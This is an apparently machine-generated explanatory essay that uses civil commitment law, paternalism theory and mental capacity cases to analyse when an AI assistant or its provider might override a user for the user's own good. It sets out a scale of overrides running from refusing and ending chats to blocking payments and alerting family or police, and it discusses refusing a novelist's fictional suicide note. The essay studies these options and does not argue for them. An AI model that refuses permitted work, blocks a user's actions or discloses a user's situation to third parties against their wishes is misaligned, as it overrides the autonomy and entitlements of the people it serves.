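# Legal thresholds for involuntary intervention as a guide to when AI may override users

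## What it means for an assistant to override a user for the user's own good

An AI assistant is a computer program, usually a chatbot, that answers people in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks for them, such as sending messages or making payments. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Some of them are a danger to themselves. An adult might tell an assistant that she means to end her life next Friday and ask it to tell nobody. The company that runs the assistant can then keep her secret or act against her wishes to protect her.

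Doctors, police officers and judges had to decide whether to override people for their own good long before chatbots existed. Many countries allow civil commitment, which lets the authorities detain a person with a mental disorder, or compel them to accept treatment, even if the person has committed no crime. Many laws also allow an emergency hold, a short detention for assessment before any hearing. Legislatures and courts have set conditions on these powers concerning the danger, the evidence and the person's right to a review. They did not write those conditions for software, and it is an open question whether assistants and their makers should follow them.

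### What counts as an override

An override is an act or refusal by an assistant or its provider (the company that runs it) that goes against a user's expressed wish in order to protect that user. Giving a crisis-line number to someone who asked for one is not an override, because it follows the user's wish. When people talk about "paternalistic" chatbots, they most often get the purpose wrong.

Suppose a user describes a plan to hurt his brother and the company calls the police. The company is protecting the brother, and it can appeal to the harm principle, the widely accepted idea that one may limit a person's liberty to stop him harming others. Motives are often mixed. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) gives the example of laws against drunk driving, which protect the driver and everyone else on the road. Grill describes one way to handle such cases, which is to look at each reason for an act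 separately instead of asking whether the act as a whole is paternalistic. If a company calls for help because a suicidal father is alone with a small child, the child's safety may justify the call even if the father's own safety would not.

A provider's general rules can also frustrate a user without being overrides. An airline's assistant that discusses only flights, for example, isn't restricting users for their own good. A rule is harder to classify when a provider writes it to protect vulnerable users but applies it to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls this "impure" paternalism, in which the people interfered with are a larger group than the people protected. The refusal overrides vulnerable users for their own good, but it restricts everyone else for somebody else's protection, which they may reasonably resent for different reasons.

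Unwelcome advice is not an override either, because the user can ignore it. People also seem to want a fair amount of it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Participants agreed that they wanted an AI to push back rather than simply validate them, but they disagreed about whether it should bring in another human in a crisis. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year had the strongest preference for responses that offered resources or a handoff over responses that kept engaging, and those with two or more risk markers had the weakest. So the users most likely to be overridden are the least inclined to want it. That doesn't prove that overrides are bad for them, since a person in crisis may refuse help that would save her. But a company can't justify overriding her by citing what its users in general want.

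Overriding a user for her own good closely resembles what philosophers call paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The match is imperfect because a user whose assistant refuses to help with a letter can still write it herself, so the refusal may not have limited her liberty. Grill mentions a broader reading in which interference includes substituting one's own judgment for another person's. Under that reading, a refusal meant to protect the user counts as interference.

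### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's line

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that the onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man does not want to fall into the river.

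Mill allowed others to stop a person for his own good only when an accident was certain and there was no time to warn him. Where there was only a danger, he held that the person alone should judge whether the risk was worth running, and that others should warn him but not stop him. He made exceptions for children and for people who were delirious or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. An assistant in a chat can nearly always give a warning, so lack of time will rarely justify overriding a user. Any justification would therefore depend mostly on Mill's exceptions.

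The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned those exceptions into a theory. In *Legal Paternalism* (Feinberg, 1971), he preferred to read Mill as defending a kind of sovereignty, in which a person has a right to choose for himself even if he chooses wrongly. Under his formula, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), the state may prevent self-harming conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or step in temporarily to find out whether it is. This is soft paternalism, which permits interference only with choices that are not adequately informed, voluntary or competent. It would let the man cross the bridge if he knew all about it and still wanted to cross. Hard paternalism permits interference with fully voluntary choices as well.

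(The words are a trap, because some writers use "soft" to mean "mild". In Feinberg's sense a police visit to a delirious man can be soft, and a one-hour delay imposed on somebody who has thought the matter through can be hard.)

As Arneson explains in a later essay, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thinks the stakes determine how voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. The larger and more irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Duress, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste and an emotional state unsuited to clear thought all make a choice less voluntary. This is sensible, but Grill observes that for a decision to die, the bar may be so high that nobody could ever be sure a person had cleared it. A theory that began by protecting choices would then protect none of this kind. Grill also warns against inferring that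 a choice is involuntary merely because its result looks terrible. Anyone who does that is imposing their own standard of what is reasonable, and is a hard paternalist without admitting it.

Arneson doesn't think hard paternalism is always wrong. Some interferences burden a person very little and save them from enormous harm, and he calls it fanaticism to insist that the right to be left alone must take priority even then. That objection is strong for small interferences, but much weaker for detention, or for telling a stranger's family about her suicidal thoughts, because these burden the person heavily.

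London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply similar ideas to AI systems. Their example is a man so caught up in conversation that he steps onto the downtown train when his friend knows he wants to go uptown. The friend drags him off. London and Heidari think the friend is justified because four things are true:

- the friend knows what the man would choose if he were thinking clearly, given his own goals;
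- the man is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice;
- there is no way to tell him in time;
- dragging him off costs him less than the wrong train would.

London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare, and they expect an AI system to often guess a person's values wrongly. The condition about ignorance arguably suits a distracted traveller better than a person who has lost their judgment, since somebody in a manic episode may have every relevant fact right. For people who can't make decisions at all, London and Heidari point instead to letting a proxy decide as the person would have, which again requires knowing the person fairly well.

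### Why commitment law is mostly soft

On its face, civil commitment looks like soft paternalism written into law. Coleman (2024) explains in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment* that US states draw on two separate powers to commit people. The police power covers people who are dangerous to others and is not paternalistic. The *parens patriae* power (Latin for "parent of the country") lets a state protect people who are unable to care for themselves, and that inability is its whole justification. The emergency hold also fits soft paternalism, since it resembles the temporary stop that Feinberg allowed for finding out what state the person is in.

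Clinicians appear to think along the same lines. *Tensions between policy and practice*, a study of how professionals in England decide on compulsory admission, combined interviews with observation of real assessments. The Mental Health Act did not require the professionals to show that a patient lacked capacity, meaning the ability to make the particular decision at the time. Yet in every observed case where they recommended detention, they described the patient as unable to understand the illness or the need for treatment. They did detain people on other grounds, but reluctantly, and one psychiatrist admitted that a colleague had worried more about avoiding blame than about the patient's interests.

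The statutes themselves permit harder paternalism than this. By Coleman's account, only about a quarter of US states make incapacity a condition of committing someone for their own good. Elsewhere, a mental illness plus behavior that endangers the person can be enough. Mental illness is a poor stand-in for incapacity, since only about half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia have impaired capacity, and the share is lower for other psychiatric diagnoses. The English study also gives a reason to be careful about the clinicians' good intentions. They did not formally assess capacity and seem to have inferred its absence from the patient's refusal, which is the inference Grill warned about. So people mostly justify commitment law on soft paternalist grounds, but the law leaves plenty of room for hard paternalism.

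### A scale of acts

An assistant or its provider can act in a range of ways, most of them much less drastic than a psychiatrist's detaining someone. From least to most intrusive, they are roughly as follows.

1. Warning the user of the danger.
2. Asking the user to confirm that they mean it.
3. Refusing to help with the request.
4. Ending the chat.
5. Blocking or delaying an action that the user told the assistant to take, such as a payment.
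6. Alerting a contact whom the user chose in advance.
7. Alerting someone the user did not choose, such as a parent or a spouse.
8. Calling the police.

Refusal is the mildest form of override. A warning is only advice, and a request for confirmation is barely more. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a common safeguard, the "hard stop", in which the chatbot refers a suicidal user to a crisis line. The referral alone is advice, but it becomes part of an override when the assistant also ends a conversation that the user wanted to continue.

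Delay is a soft measure when it gives an impulsive person time to think again. But as *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) points out in discussing waiting periods, a delay applies equally to people who had already considered their choice carefully, so it isn't wholly soft on Feinberg's test.

The last three acts are external alerts, which are messages about a user's risk that the company sends to someone outside the conversation. Whether the user agreed beforehand matters a good deal. Grill gives the example of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said once the Sirens began to sing. London and Heidari give a more everyday example, software that people install before going out drinking to stop themselves sending messages they would regret. Laukkonen and colleagues make the same distinction between guidance that a user has authorized and goals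 that somebody else enforces on the user's behalf. Naming an emergency contact in advance can be this kind of consent. Grill, writing about such arrangements in general, calls it an open and difficult question whether the user may withdraw consent in the middle of a crisis.

The order is only approximate. Ending a chat may distress someone who has nobody else to talk to more than holding a payment until morning would distress another user. The scale also doesn't determine how far along it an assistant should go. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which argues that assistants should owe their users duties like those of a trustee, suggests considering how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects only the user or other people too.

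### Four cases

Case A. An adult tells an assistant that they plan to kill themselves and gives a date. They ask that nobody be told.

In Case B, an adult has given an assistant access to their bank account. Late one evening, writing fast and apparently manic, they order it to move their life savings into a new venture that night.

In Case C, an adult with kidney failure has decided to stop dialysis, knowing that they will die without it. They are lucid and want help writing to the hospital.

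In Case D, a novelist asks for a suicide note in a character's voice. Nothing else in the conversation suggests that the novelist is in danger.

### Four questions

Detaining a person for their own good requires a legal ground. The usual one is danger to oneself, and many US states add grave disability, the inability to meet one's basic needs because of a mental disorder. Case A fits these grounds easily, but Case B may not. Coleman reports that most states commit people for their own good only where there is a risk of death or serious physical injury, and losing one's savings is neither. But holding a bank transfer restricts a person much less than detention does, so perhaps a less serious risk could justify it.

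Case C depends entirely on whether the person is able to make this decision. Outside psychiatry, patients with capacity have a near-absolute right to refuse treatment. Coleman's example is the Jehovah's Witness who may decline a blood transfusion that would very probably save their life. The harm in case C is as severe and final as in case A, so severity can't be what separates the two cases.

A threshold for overriding a user has to specify how sure the assistant must be, and of what. The novelist in case D wants a text that might read exactly like a real suicide note, and the assistant has only the conversation to go on. If it refuses whenever there is any chance the novel is a pretext, it will refuse many novelists, but if it waits for certainty, it will sometimes help write a note for a person who is about to die.

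It also matters who decides to override the user and who can review the decision afterwards. A detained patient can expect someone other than the detaining doctor, often a judge, to review the case. A reviewer could release a held payment the next morning, but if the company in case A tells the user's family, no later review can undo the disclosure.

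## The grounds on which a person may be detained for treatment

American hospitals once needed very little legal ground to hold a patient. In the late nineteenth century a mental illness and a recommendation for treatment were enough, according to SAMHSA's *Legal Tools Throughout the Behavioral Health Care Continuum* (2026), a guide from the federal agency for mental health and addiction services. From the 1960s on, courts and legislatures added conditions about danger and about alternatives to hospital. Each US state writes its own law and other countries differ again, but a typical modern statute has four elements:

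1. The person has a mental disorder.
2. The risk comes from that disorder.
3. The person is a danger to themselves or to others, or is gravely disabled.
4. Nothing less restrictive than detention would do.

### A disorder that causes the risk

The leading European case concerns a Dutchman, Frits Winterwerp, whom the authorities put in a psychiatric hospital in 1968. Dutch courts renewed the order year after year on the strength of his doctors' reports, while he insisted that he was neither ill nor dangerous. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the lawful detention of "persons of unsound mind" but doesn't define the phrase. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for such a detention:

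- Except in an emergency, objective medical expertise must reliably show that the person has a true mental disorder.
- The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement.
- The confinement stays valid only while the disorder persists.

The judges added that a country can't detain someone just because his views or behavior depart from the local norm. Winterwerp still lost this part of the case because the judges accepted the medical evidence against him. He won on procedure because the Dutch courts had given him almost no chance to argue his side, according to the Council of Europe's summary of *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*.

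None of these conditions mentions danger. The outcome depends almost entirely on what "warrants" confinement, and the judges left national authorities some discretion over that. They observed that Dutch courts in practice confined only people whose disorder made them an actual danger to themselves or others, but did not make danger a requirement across Europe.

The link between disorder and risk is easy to overlook. California's statute, for example, covers people who cannot meet their basic needs "as a result of" a disorder. A man with schizophrenia who sleeps in his car because rents have doubled has no shelter, but his illness may have nothing to do with it. (It may also have cost him the job that used to pay the rent, which is why the link can be hard to judge.)

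### Danger and grave disability

Kenneth Donaldson spent nearly fifteen years in a Florida state hospital. His father thought he had delusions, and in January 1957 a county judge committed him with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. Donaldson had never endangered anyone, and there was no evidence that he had ever been suicidal. The hospital confined him without real treatment, and for long periods it kept him in a room with sixty patients, many of them under criminal commitment. In 1963 a halfway house offered to take him. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, replied that Donaldson could go only to his parents, who were too old and infirm to look after him. A college friend then offered four times to take him, and O'Connor refused each time. When Donaldson got out, he immediately found a responsible job in hotel administration.

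Donaldson sued, and a jury awarded him damages. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that O'Connor had violated his right to liberty, though it sent the damages award back to the lower court. The Court held narrowly that a state may not confine, "without more", a nondangerous person who can survive safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing and responsible family or friends.

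The justices expressly declined to decide whether a state may confine a harmless person to treat them, so the ruling doesn't establish that states may commit only dangerous people. They also didn't explain what "more" would have been enough. SAMHSA gives the usual reading, that "more" means either more danger or more treatment than there was in Donaldson's case.

The words about surviving safely matter as much as the word "nondangerous". In a passage Coleman quotes, the justices said that a person is literally dangerous to himself if he is helpless to avoid the hazards of freedom. This is the idea behind grave disability. Someone who stops eating because he believes his food is poisoned may not want to come to harm. Some states treat such helplessness as a form of danger to self, while others list grave disability as a separate ground.

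Coleman's survey of the statutes shows that states also differ on how severe a person's condition must be. Washington's supreme court has read grave disability to require the same danger of serious harm as any other commitment. Indiana's statute is looser, covering people who are "in danger of coming to harm" because their judgment or behavior has obviously deteriorated and they can no longer function independently. Alaska and, since 2022, Utah go further and allow commitment for severe mental distress that is destroying a person's ability to function, even without physical danger.

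### How close the danger must be

In October 1971 two police officers detained Alberta Lessard outside her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, after an alleged suicide attempt. A judge repeatedly extended her detention without telling her. At her commitment hearing, 26 days after the police detained her, a hospital psychiatrist testified that she had no present suicidal tendencies. Lessard offered to accept outpatient treatment. The judge committed her anyway and gave no reason except that she was mentally ill.

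In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin declared Lessard's commitment invalid. It held that the state must show an "extreme likelihood" that the person will do immediate harm to themselves or others if left free, and must base that prediction on a recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm.

The three judges had little faith in predictions of behavior or in diagnoses. They quoted scholars who thought a psychiatrist could "shoehorn" almost anyone into the class of the mentally ill. They noted that people with heart disease may refuse to go to hospital, and thought people with mental illnesses should have the same choice unless the state could prove that the illness left them unable to decide.

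The Supreme Court vacated the ruling twice before the district court reinstated it in 1976, according to the Treatment Advocacy Center, which nonetheless credits it with transforming mental health law. States quickly rewrote their statutes to focus on danger. In *Suzuki v. Alba*, a federal court applied the same test and struck down part of Hawaii's law because it did not require a recent act, attempt or threat. Coleman notes that most statutes now require an "imminent" or "substantial" risk, though the Supreme Court has never explicitly held that the Constitution requires this.

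In *United States Ex Rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois observed that nobody had tried to measure whether a recent overt act makes danger easier to predict. Requiring such an act is easier to defend on grounds of fairness, because it gives a court something to check besides a psychiatrist's opinion. The obvious drawback is that the first overt act may be fatal. Accepting threats as well as acts reduces this risk considerably in suicide cases, since a person who announces a plan has arguably made a threat. It helps much less when someone is slowly starving and has threatened nothing.

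### The least restrictive alternative

Even a person who is in danger because of a mental disorder may not need a locked ward. Under the least restrictive alternative rule, the state may restrict a person's liberty only as much as its purpose requires.

The rule's best-known source is the case of Catherine Lake, a sixty-year-old woman whom a policeman found wandering in Washington, D.C., in 1962. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease associated with aging. She had a poor memory and sometimes didn't know where she was, but a psychiatrist testified that she needed "attention" rather than constant medical supervision and that a nursing home would be enough. The trial court kept her in a psychiatric hospital and told her she could apply again if she showed that another facility would take her.

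The D.C. Circuit's *Lake v. Cameron* (1966) put that burden on the government, which, unlike her, had the means to find out what was available. It told the trial court to consider home health aides, day care, foster care, public money for private care, and an identification card so that the police could take her home when she got lost. It also called for every effort to find something she might accept.

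Warren Burger, who later became Chief Justice, dissented. He argued that a court is not a social agency and should not survey a city's welfare services. Lake had asked only for her release, and the majority left her confined while the alternatives were studied, so his complaint about the remedy is fair. The majority also expressly left open what should happen if the search found nothing, and a rule that prefers home care does not help a patient in a city where none is available.

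The majority based its decision on a D.C. statute, so the decision did not bind the states. But SAMHSA reports that nearly two-thirds of state commitment laws later adopted the language of the least restrictive alternative. *Lessard* made the rule more detailed by requiring whoever recommends full-time hospitalization to prove what alternatives exist, which of them they investigated and why those would not work.

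By SAMHSA's count, 48 states and the District of Columbia let a judge order a person to follow a treatment plan while living in the community, as an alternative to detention. Staff can't force the person to take medication under such an order, though refusing may lead to an evaluation in hospital. Studies have linked these orders to fewer hospital stays and arrests, but most of the American data comes from New York and is more than ten years old.

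### California and England compared

California's Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967 allows detention on three grounds, which San Bernardino County's *What is Senate Bill 43?* lists as danger to self, danger to others and grave disability. For decades, grave disability meant that a mental disorder left a person unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. Senate Bill 43 (SB 43), which the governor signed in October 2023, widened that definition by adding severe substance use disorders to the conditions that count, and "personal safety" and "necessary medical care" to the list of basic needs. Los Angeles County's *California Senate Bill 43* and Orange County's *California Senate Bill 43 (SB43)* both give 1 January 2026 as the date the change took effect locally.

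The two new needs have statutory definitions, which San Diego's Patient Advocacy Program reproduces. "Personal safety" is the ability to survive safely in the community without involuntary detention or treatment. This definition resembles the language of *Donaldson*, but it is nearly circular because it makes the person's need for detention part of the test for detaining them. The definition of "necessary medical care" is more precise. It covers care that a licensed practitioner considers necessary to stop an existing physical condition from seriously deteriorating, where the condition would probably lead to serious bodily injury if left untreated.

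In England and Wales the starting point is much broader. The Mental Health Act 1983 allows detention for treatment if a person has a mental disorder "of a nature or degree" that makes hospital treatment appropriate, and the treatment is necessary for their health or safety or to protect other people. Because it is enough that treatment is necessary for the person's health, a patient whose illness would get worse without it can qualify without being in immediate danger. The Mental Health Act 2025 amends the 1983 Act to require a risk of serious harm, and clinicians must weigh the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm.

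| | California, with SB 43 | England and Wales, 1983 wording | England and Wales, 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Mental health disorder; for grave disability, also a severe substance use disorder | Mental disorder of a nature or degree that makes hospital treatment appropriate | Psychiatric disorder of that nature or degree; autism or learning disability alone no longer suffices |
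| Risk | Danger to self, danger to others, or grave disability | Health or safety of the patient, or protection of others | Serious harm to the health or safety of the patient or another person |
| Link | The risk must result from the disorder | Treatment must be necessary to meet the risk | Serious harm may follow unless the patient receives treatment |
| Alternatives | For "personal safety", whether the person can survive safely without detention | Treatment is impossible without detention | Treatment is impossible without detention |

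The English columns describe detention for treatment. The 2025 wording likewise allows a shorter detention for assessment only if serious harm may occur when the hospital does not detain the patient.

The new English grounds are not yet in force. The 2025 Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell records in *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act*, but the section on grounds needs a separate order to take effect. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the parts that took effect in February 2026, which mostly concern offenders and prisoners, and gives no date for most of the rest. Two more sections took effect in April, but neither changes the grounds. Camden Council, a London authority, expects no substantial changes before 2027 and tells its staff to keep using the 1983 criteria. *The Mental Health Act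 2025*, a guide by the law firm Hempsons, mentions a suggestion that full implementation could take up to ten years.

California has widened its grounds for detention, and England is preparing to narrow its own. The two laws are becoming more alike because California's started from a short list of physical needs and England's from a general concern for the patient's health.

### The push to widen the grounds

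In the United States, pressure to widen the grounds has come mostly from cities with many people living on the streets. In November 2022 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, told first responders that they could take people to hospital for being unable to meet their basic needs, even if nobody had seen them do anything dangerous. The sponsors of California's SB 43 included a coalition of big-city mayors, two psychiatrists' associations and the state branch of NAMI, a mental health advocacy group. The Assembly passed the bill 65–0, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2023).

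On 24 July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*. It encourages the commitment of people with mental illness who are a risk to themselves or the public, or who live on the streets and can't care for themselves. It also directs the Attorney General to seek the reversal of court precedents that impede this policy. An executive order can't change a state's commitment statute or overrule *Donaldson*, so it can only have an effect through lawsuits, grants and advice to the states.

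Supporters of wider grounds argue that if the law requires danger before detention, treatment comes too late. Hoffman, a professor of psychiatry and law at the University of Virginia, reviewed an older version of this argument, built on anecdotes about patients who "died with their rights on". In one of them, two women had stood staring mutely at each other on a street corner for hours. Local attorneys told the police that neither met the test of imminent danger, and about thirty hours later the police found that the women had apparently carried out a suicide pact. We can't estimate from a handful of such stories how many people a looser test would have detained needlessly, but they do show that people can die when a strict test prevents their detention.

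The other main argument concerns people who don't know they are ill. A woman may refuse her medication because her illness makes her believe it is part of a plot. This soft paternalist argument is a good one when the facts support it.

Poor insight is hard to identify, because patients who simply disagree with their doctors can look the same in their records. SAMHSA warns that many factors contribute to it and calls for more research. Winterwerp's doctors recorded that he was unaware of his condition. Donaldson, too, denied for years that he was ill. When his case reached the Supreme Court, Burger wrote separately that acknowledging an illness was the first step in treating it and that Donaldson's refusal was relevant to O'Connor's defense. But Donaldson had supported himself for about fourteen years before his commitment and went straight back to work after it.

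Coleman accepts that involuntary hospitalization can save people who are actively suicidal, but he objects to extending it to people who face no immediate threat to life. He finds no evidence of lasting benefit once a crisis has passed, and he cites a 2022 systematic review that could not rule out that patients comply less with treatment after a compulsory stay. In one study, many young people said that commitment had made them unwilling to disclose suicidal feelings. Patients who felt coerced into hospital were also more likely to attempt suicide after they left. This last finding needs some caution because the patients who face the most coercion may also be the most unwell, and no study can easily separate the effects of coercion from those of illness.

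People who are committed can lose their homes and jobs as well, and commitment disproportionately affects Black and poor patients. Coleman also points out that there are too few psychiatric beds even for the people existing laws cover. He would rather spend the money on supportive housing and community care.

The two sides of this argument are often talking about different patients. Coleman's evidence on lasting benefit doesn't count against a few days in hospital for somebody who would otherwise die this week, and the case of the women on the street corner gives little reason to hold a homeless man for months because he lives badly. Longer holds are a real possibility in California, where, according to Yolo County, a finding of grave disability can lead to a conservatorship, in which someone else makes the person's treatment decisions for up to a year at a time.

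### The charge of discrimination

Another objection would remain even if commitment worked well. Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) provides that the existence of a disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads this as a ban on commitment laws. In its 2015 guidelines, the committee also rejected the defense that such laws require danger as well as a disorder.

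The objection compares two people who are equally likely to get themselves killed this year, one because of bipolar disorder and the other because he climbs mountains without a rope. Commitment law lets the state detain only the first. The judges in *Lessard* had noticed the same asymmetry with violence. They quoted the remark that no law would let the state confine a man because a sociologist thought him eighty per cent likely to commit a felony, and observed that a psychiatrist who recommended confinement in the same circumstances would probably succeed.

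States that keep these laws reply that they detain people because of a serious risk or need for treatment arising from a disorder, not because of disability itself, and that most people with a disorder never meet that test. When the Netherlands ratified the UN convention in 2016, it declared its understanding that the convention allows compulsory treatment as a last resort and with legal safeguards. European governments can also point to the European Convention on Human Rights, which lists unsoundness of mind among the permitted grounds for detention. The United States signed the UN convention but is not bound by it because it never ratified it.

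This reply answers the charge that states lock people up merely for having a diagnosis, but not the comparison with the climber. When two people are in equal danger, the diagnosis still determines which one the state may detain.

A legislature could answer this objection by removing disorder from the test. Northern Ireland's Mental Capacity Act 2016, which Coleman offers as a model, applies one standard whatever the cause of the problem. It generally allows detention only if the person lacks capacity and the intervention is in their best interests. Coleman concedes that the Act deals poorly with people whose illness makes them dangerous to others. The Act would not satisfy the UN committee, which also objects to capacity tests, citing Article 12.

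### Which elements the four cases meet

The novelist in case D meets none of them. Writing a character's suicide note is not a threat to do anything, and there is no sign of a disorder.

In case A, the user has a suicide plan and a date, and so is in danger on any definition. The plan can count as the recent threat that *Lessard* required. A date next Friday is close enough for almost any statute, whereas one ten months away might fail a strict imminence test but still satisfy the English one. A disorder is harder to establish, because a wish to die is not a diagnosis and the conversation contains no medical evidence. *Winterwerp* allows detention without such evidence in an emergency, which would justify a short hold but not much more. It is also unclear whether the user would accept something less restrictive than hospital, as the plaintiff in *Lessard* offered to do. The user has asked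 for secrecy but hasn't necessarily refused all help.

Case B is close to the reverse. If the user really is manic, a disorder is plainly driving the transfer, but the harm is financial, which most US states don't count. SB 43 wouldn't clearly change that, because losing the savings wouldn't leave the user without food or shelter tonight. Europe is less strict about this. Winterwerp's medical records described how he had taken the family savings abroad to pursue fanciful schemes and soon became penniless, and the judges counted his "fairly serious acts" as part of the evidence that justified detaining him. Under the 1983 English wording, a doctor could also argue that untreated mania was damaging the user's health. But detention would still be hard to defend if delaying the payment until morning would protect the money.

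The dialysis patient in case C will certainly die without treatment, and dialysis fits SB 43's definition of "necessary medical care" almost exactly. The patient can still refuse it because the law requires the failure to get care to result from a mental health or severe substance use disorder, and this patient has kidney failure and is thinking clearly. If the patient had also been diagnosed with depression, someone would have to determine whether the depression was causing the refusal.

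## When a person lacks the capacity to decide

A diagnosis of depression would not by itself stop the dialysis patient from refusing treatment. An English judge would ask whether the patient has the capacity to make this decision now. A person can have the capacity to choose where to live but not to sell a house, and can lose capacity during a fever and regain it two days later. American writers often call capacity "competence". *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations* reserves "competency" for a court's finding about a person's overall abilities, but many authors use the words interchangeably.

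### The English test

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, begins with five principles:

- Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it.
- Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.
- An unwise decision is not enough to show that a person is unable to decide.
- Whoever acts for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests.
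- Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose with less restriction of the person's rights and freedom.

The test has two parts. The person must be unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate a decision. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. A person who needs a very simple explanation, or remembers the information only for a short time, can still have capacity. Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody can infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition. Whoever alleges a lack of capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

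Judges first decide whether the person is unable to make the decision, and then consider what causes that inability. An assessor who starts with a diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder, may assume that it explains any odd decision. The Court of Appeal has warned that starting with the diagnosis weakens the causal link that the Act requires.

The principle about unwise decisions is probably the hardest to follow, because doctors rarely question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. According to a 2014 judgment published by BioDiritto, doctors disagreed about a woman who refused an amputation. Some thought she lacked capacity, while others thought she was simply making a choice they disagreed with. The judge, Peter Jackson, warned against letting her refusal of medical advice settle the question, because concern for her welfare would then determine the finding on capacity.

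### Four abilities and an interview to measure them

The usual American account of capacity comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), they derived four abilities from the legal standards: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice.

Appreciation is the least familiar of these. A man who can explain what gangrene does but insists that his black toes are only dirty understands the information without appreciating that it applies to him. The English test has no separate heading for appreciation and covers most such cases under "use or weigh". Expressing a choice includes sticking to it long enough for doctors to act on it, according to MDedge.

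Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague later built an interview around the four abilities and tested it in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). The interviewer tells the patient about their condition, the recommended treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each, then asks questions and scores the answers 2 (adequate), 1 (partial) or 0 (inadequate). This takes a trained examiner 15 to 20 minutes. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* found the interview to be the most frequently used measure in its field.

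The score ranges below come from *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*. The agreement figures come from Western University's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*. They measure agreement among three raters who scored 20 patients and 20 other people, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Ability | What the interviewer looks for | Score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
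| Understanding | The patient can explain the condition, the treatment and its risks and benefits | 0–6 | 0.99 |
| Appreciation | The patient recognizes that this applies to them | 0–4 | 0.87 |
| Reasoning | The patient can compare the options and their consequences | 0–8 | 0.91 |
| Expressing a choice | The patient states a choice | 0–2 | 0.97 |

The manual has no total score and no pass mark, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs. Leaving out a total is sensible, because the man with the black toes might score full marks for understanding and none for appreciation, and a total would hide the problem. But without a pass mark, raters can agree almost perfectly on the scores and still disagree about whether the patient may refuse.

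### Two patients who refused treatment

*Re C* (1994) concerned a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his right foot. A surgeon advised amputation below the knee and thought the man had little chance of surviving without it. The patient refused but accepted less drastic treatment and improved, according to the barristers' chambers 4PB in *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)*. The hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

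According to a legal note from University Hospital Southampton, the man had grandiose delusions. But Mr Justice Thorpe found that he had understood and retained the information about the amputation, that "in his own way he believes it", and that he had made a clear choice. The Independent's *Law Report* set out the rule: a patient who understands the nature, purpose and effects of a treatment can refuse it even if chronic mental illness impairs his general capacity. Thorpe barred the hospital from amputating without the man's written consent. The man recovered, but he would have had the same right to refuse if the surgeon had been correct.

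The second case, the Court of Protection's *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), is much closer to the facts of case C. A woman of about fifty had survived a suicide attempt that damaged her liver and kidneys. She needed dialysis three times a week, and one of her consultants put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 per cent. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. After several weeks of treatment she refused to continue, and the hospital asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity.

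The hospital accepted that she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate a decision, so the case depended on whether she could use or weigh that information. Two psychiatrists thought she couldn't. They described her thinking as rigid, said she wouldn't accept her good prognosis or imagine recovering, and attributed this to a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity, but he didn't explain why in his report.

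Mr Justice MacDonald compared her statements with the hospital's notes and found that her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the psychiatrists supposed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. On other occasions she plainly accepted that she might recover and said that she didn't want to. She was exhausted, in pain, and afraid of growing old and of spending her life on dialysis. MacDonald concluded that she had considered her prognosis and given it no weight, which is different from being unable to weigh it. He also thought one of the psychiatrists had set the test too high by expecting balanced, nuanced reasoning from her. She was free to refuse, and *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another* notes that she later died.

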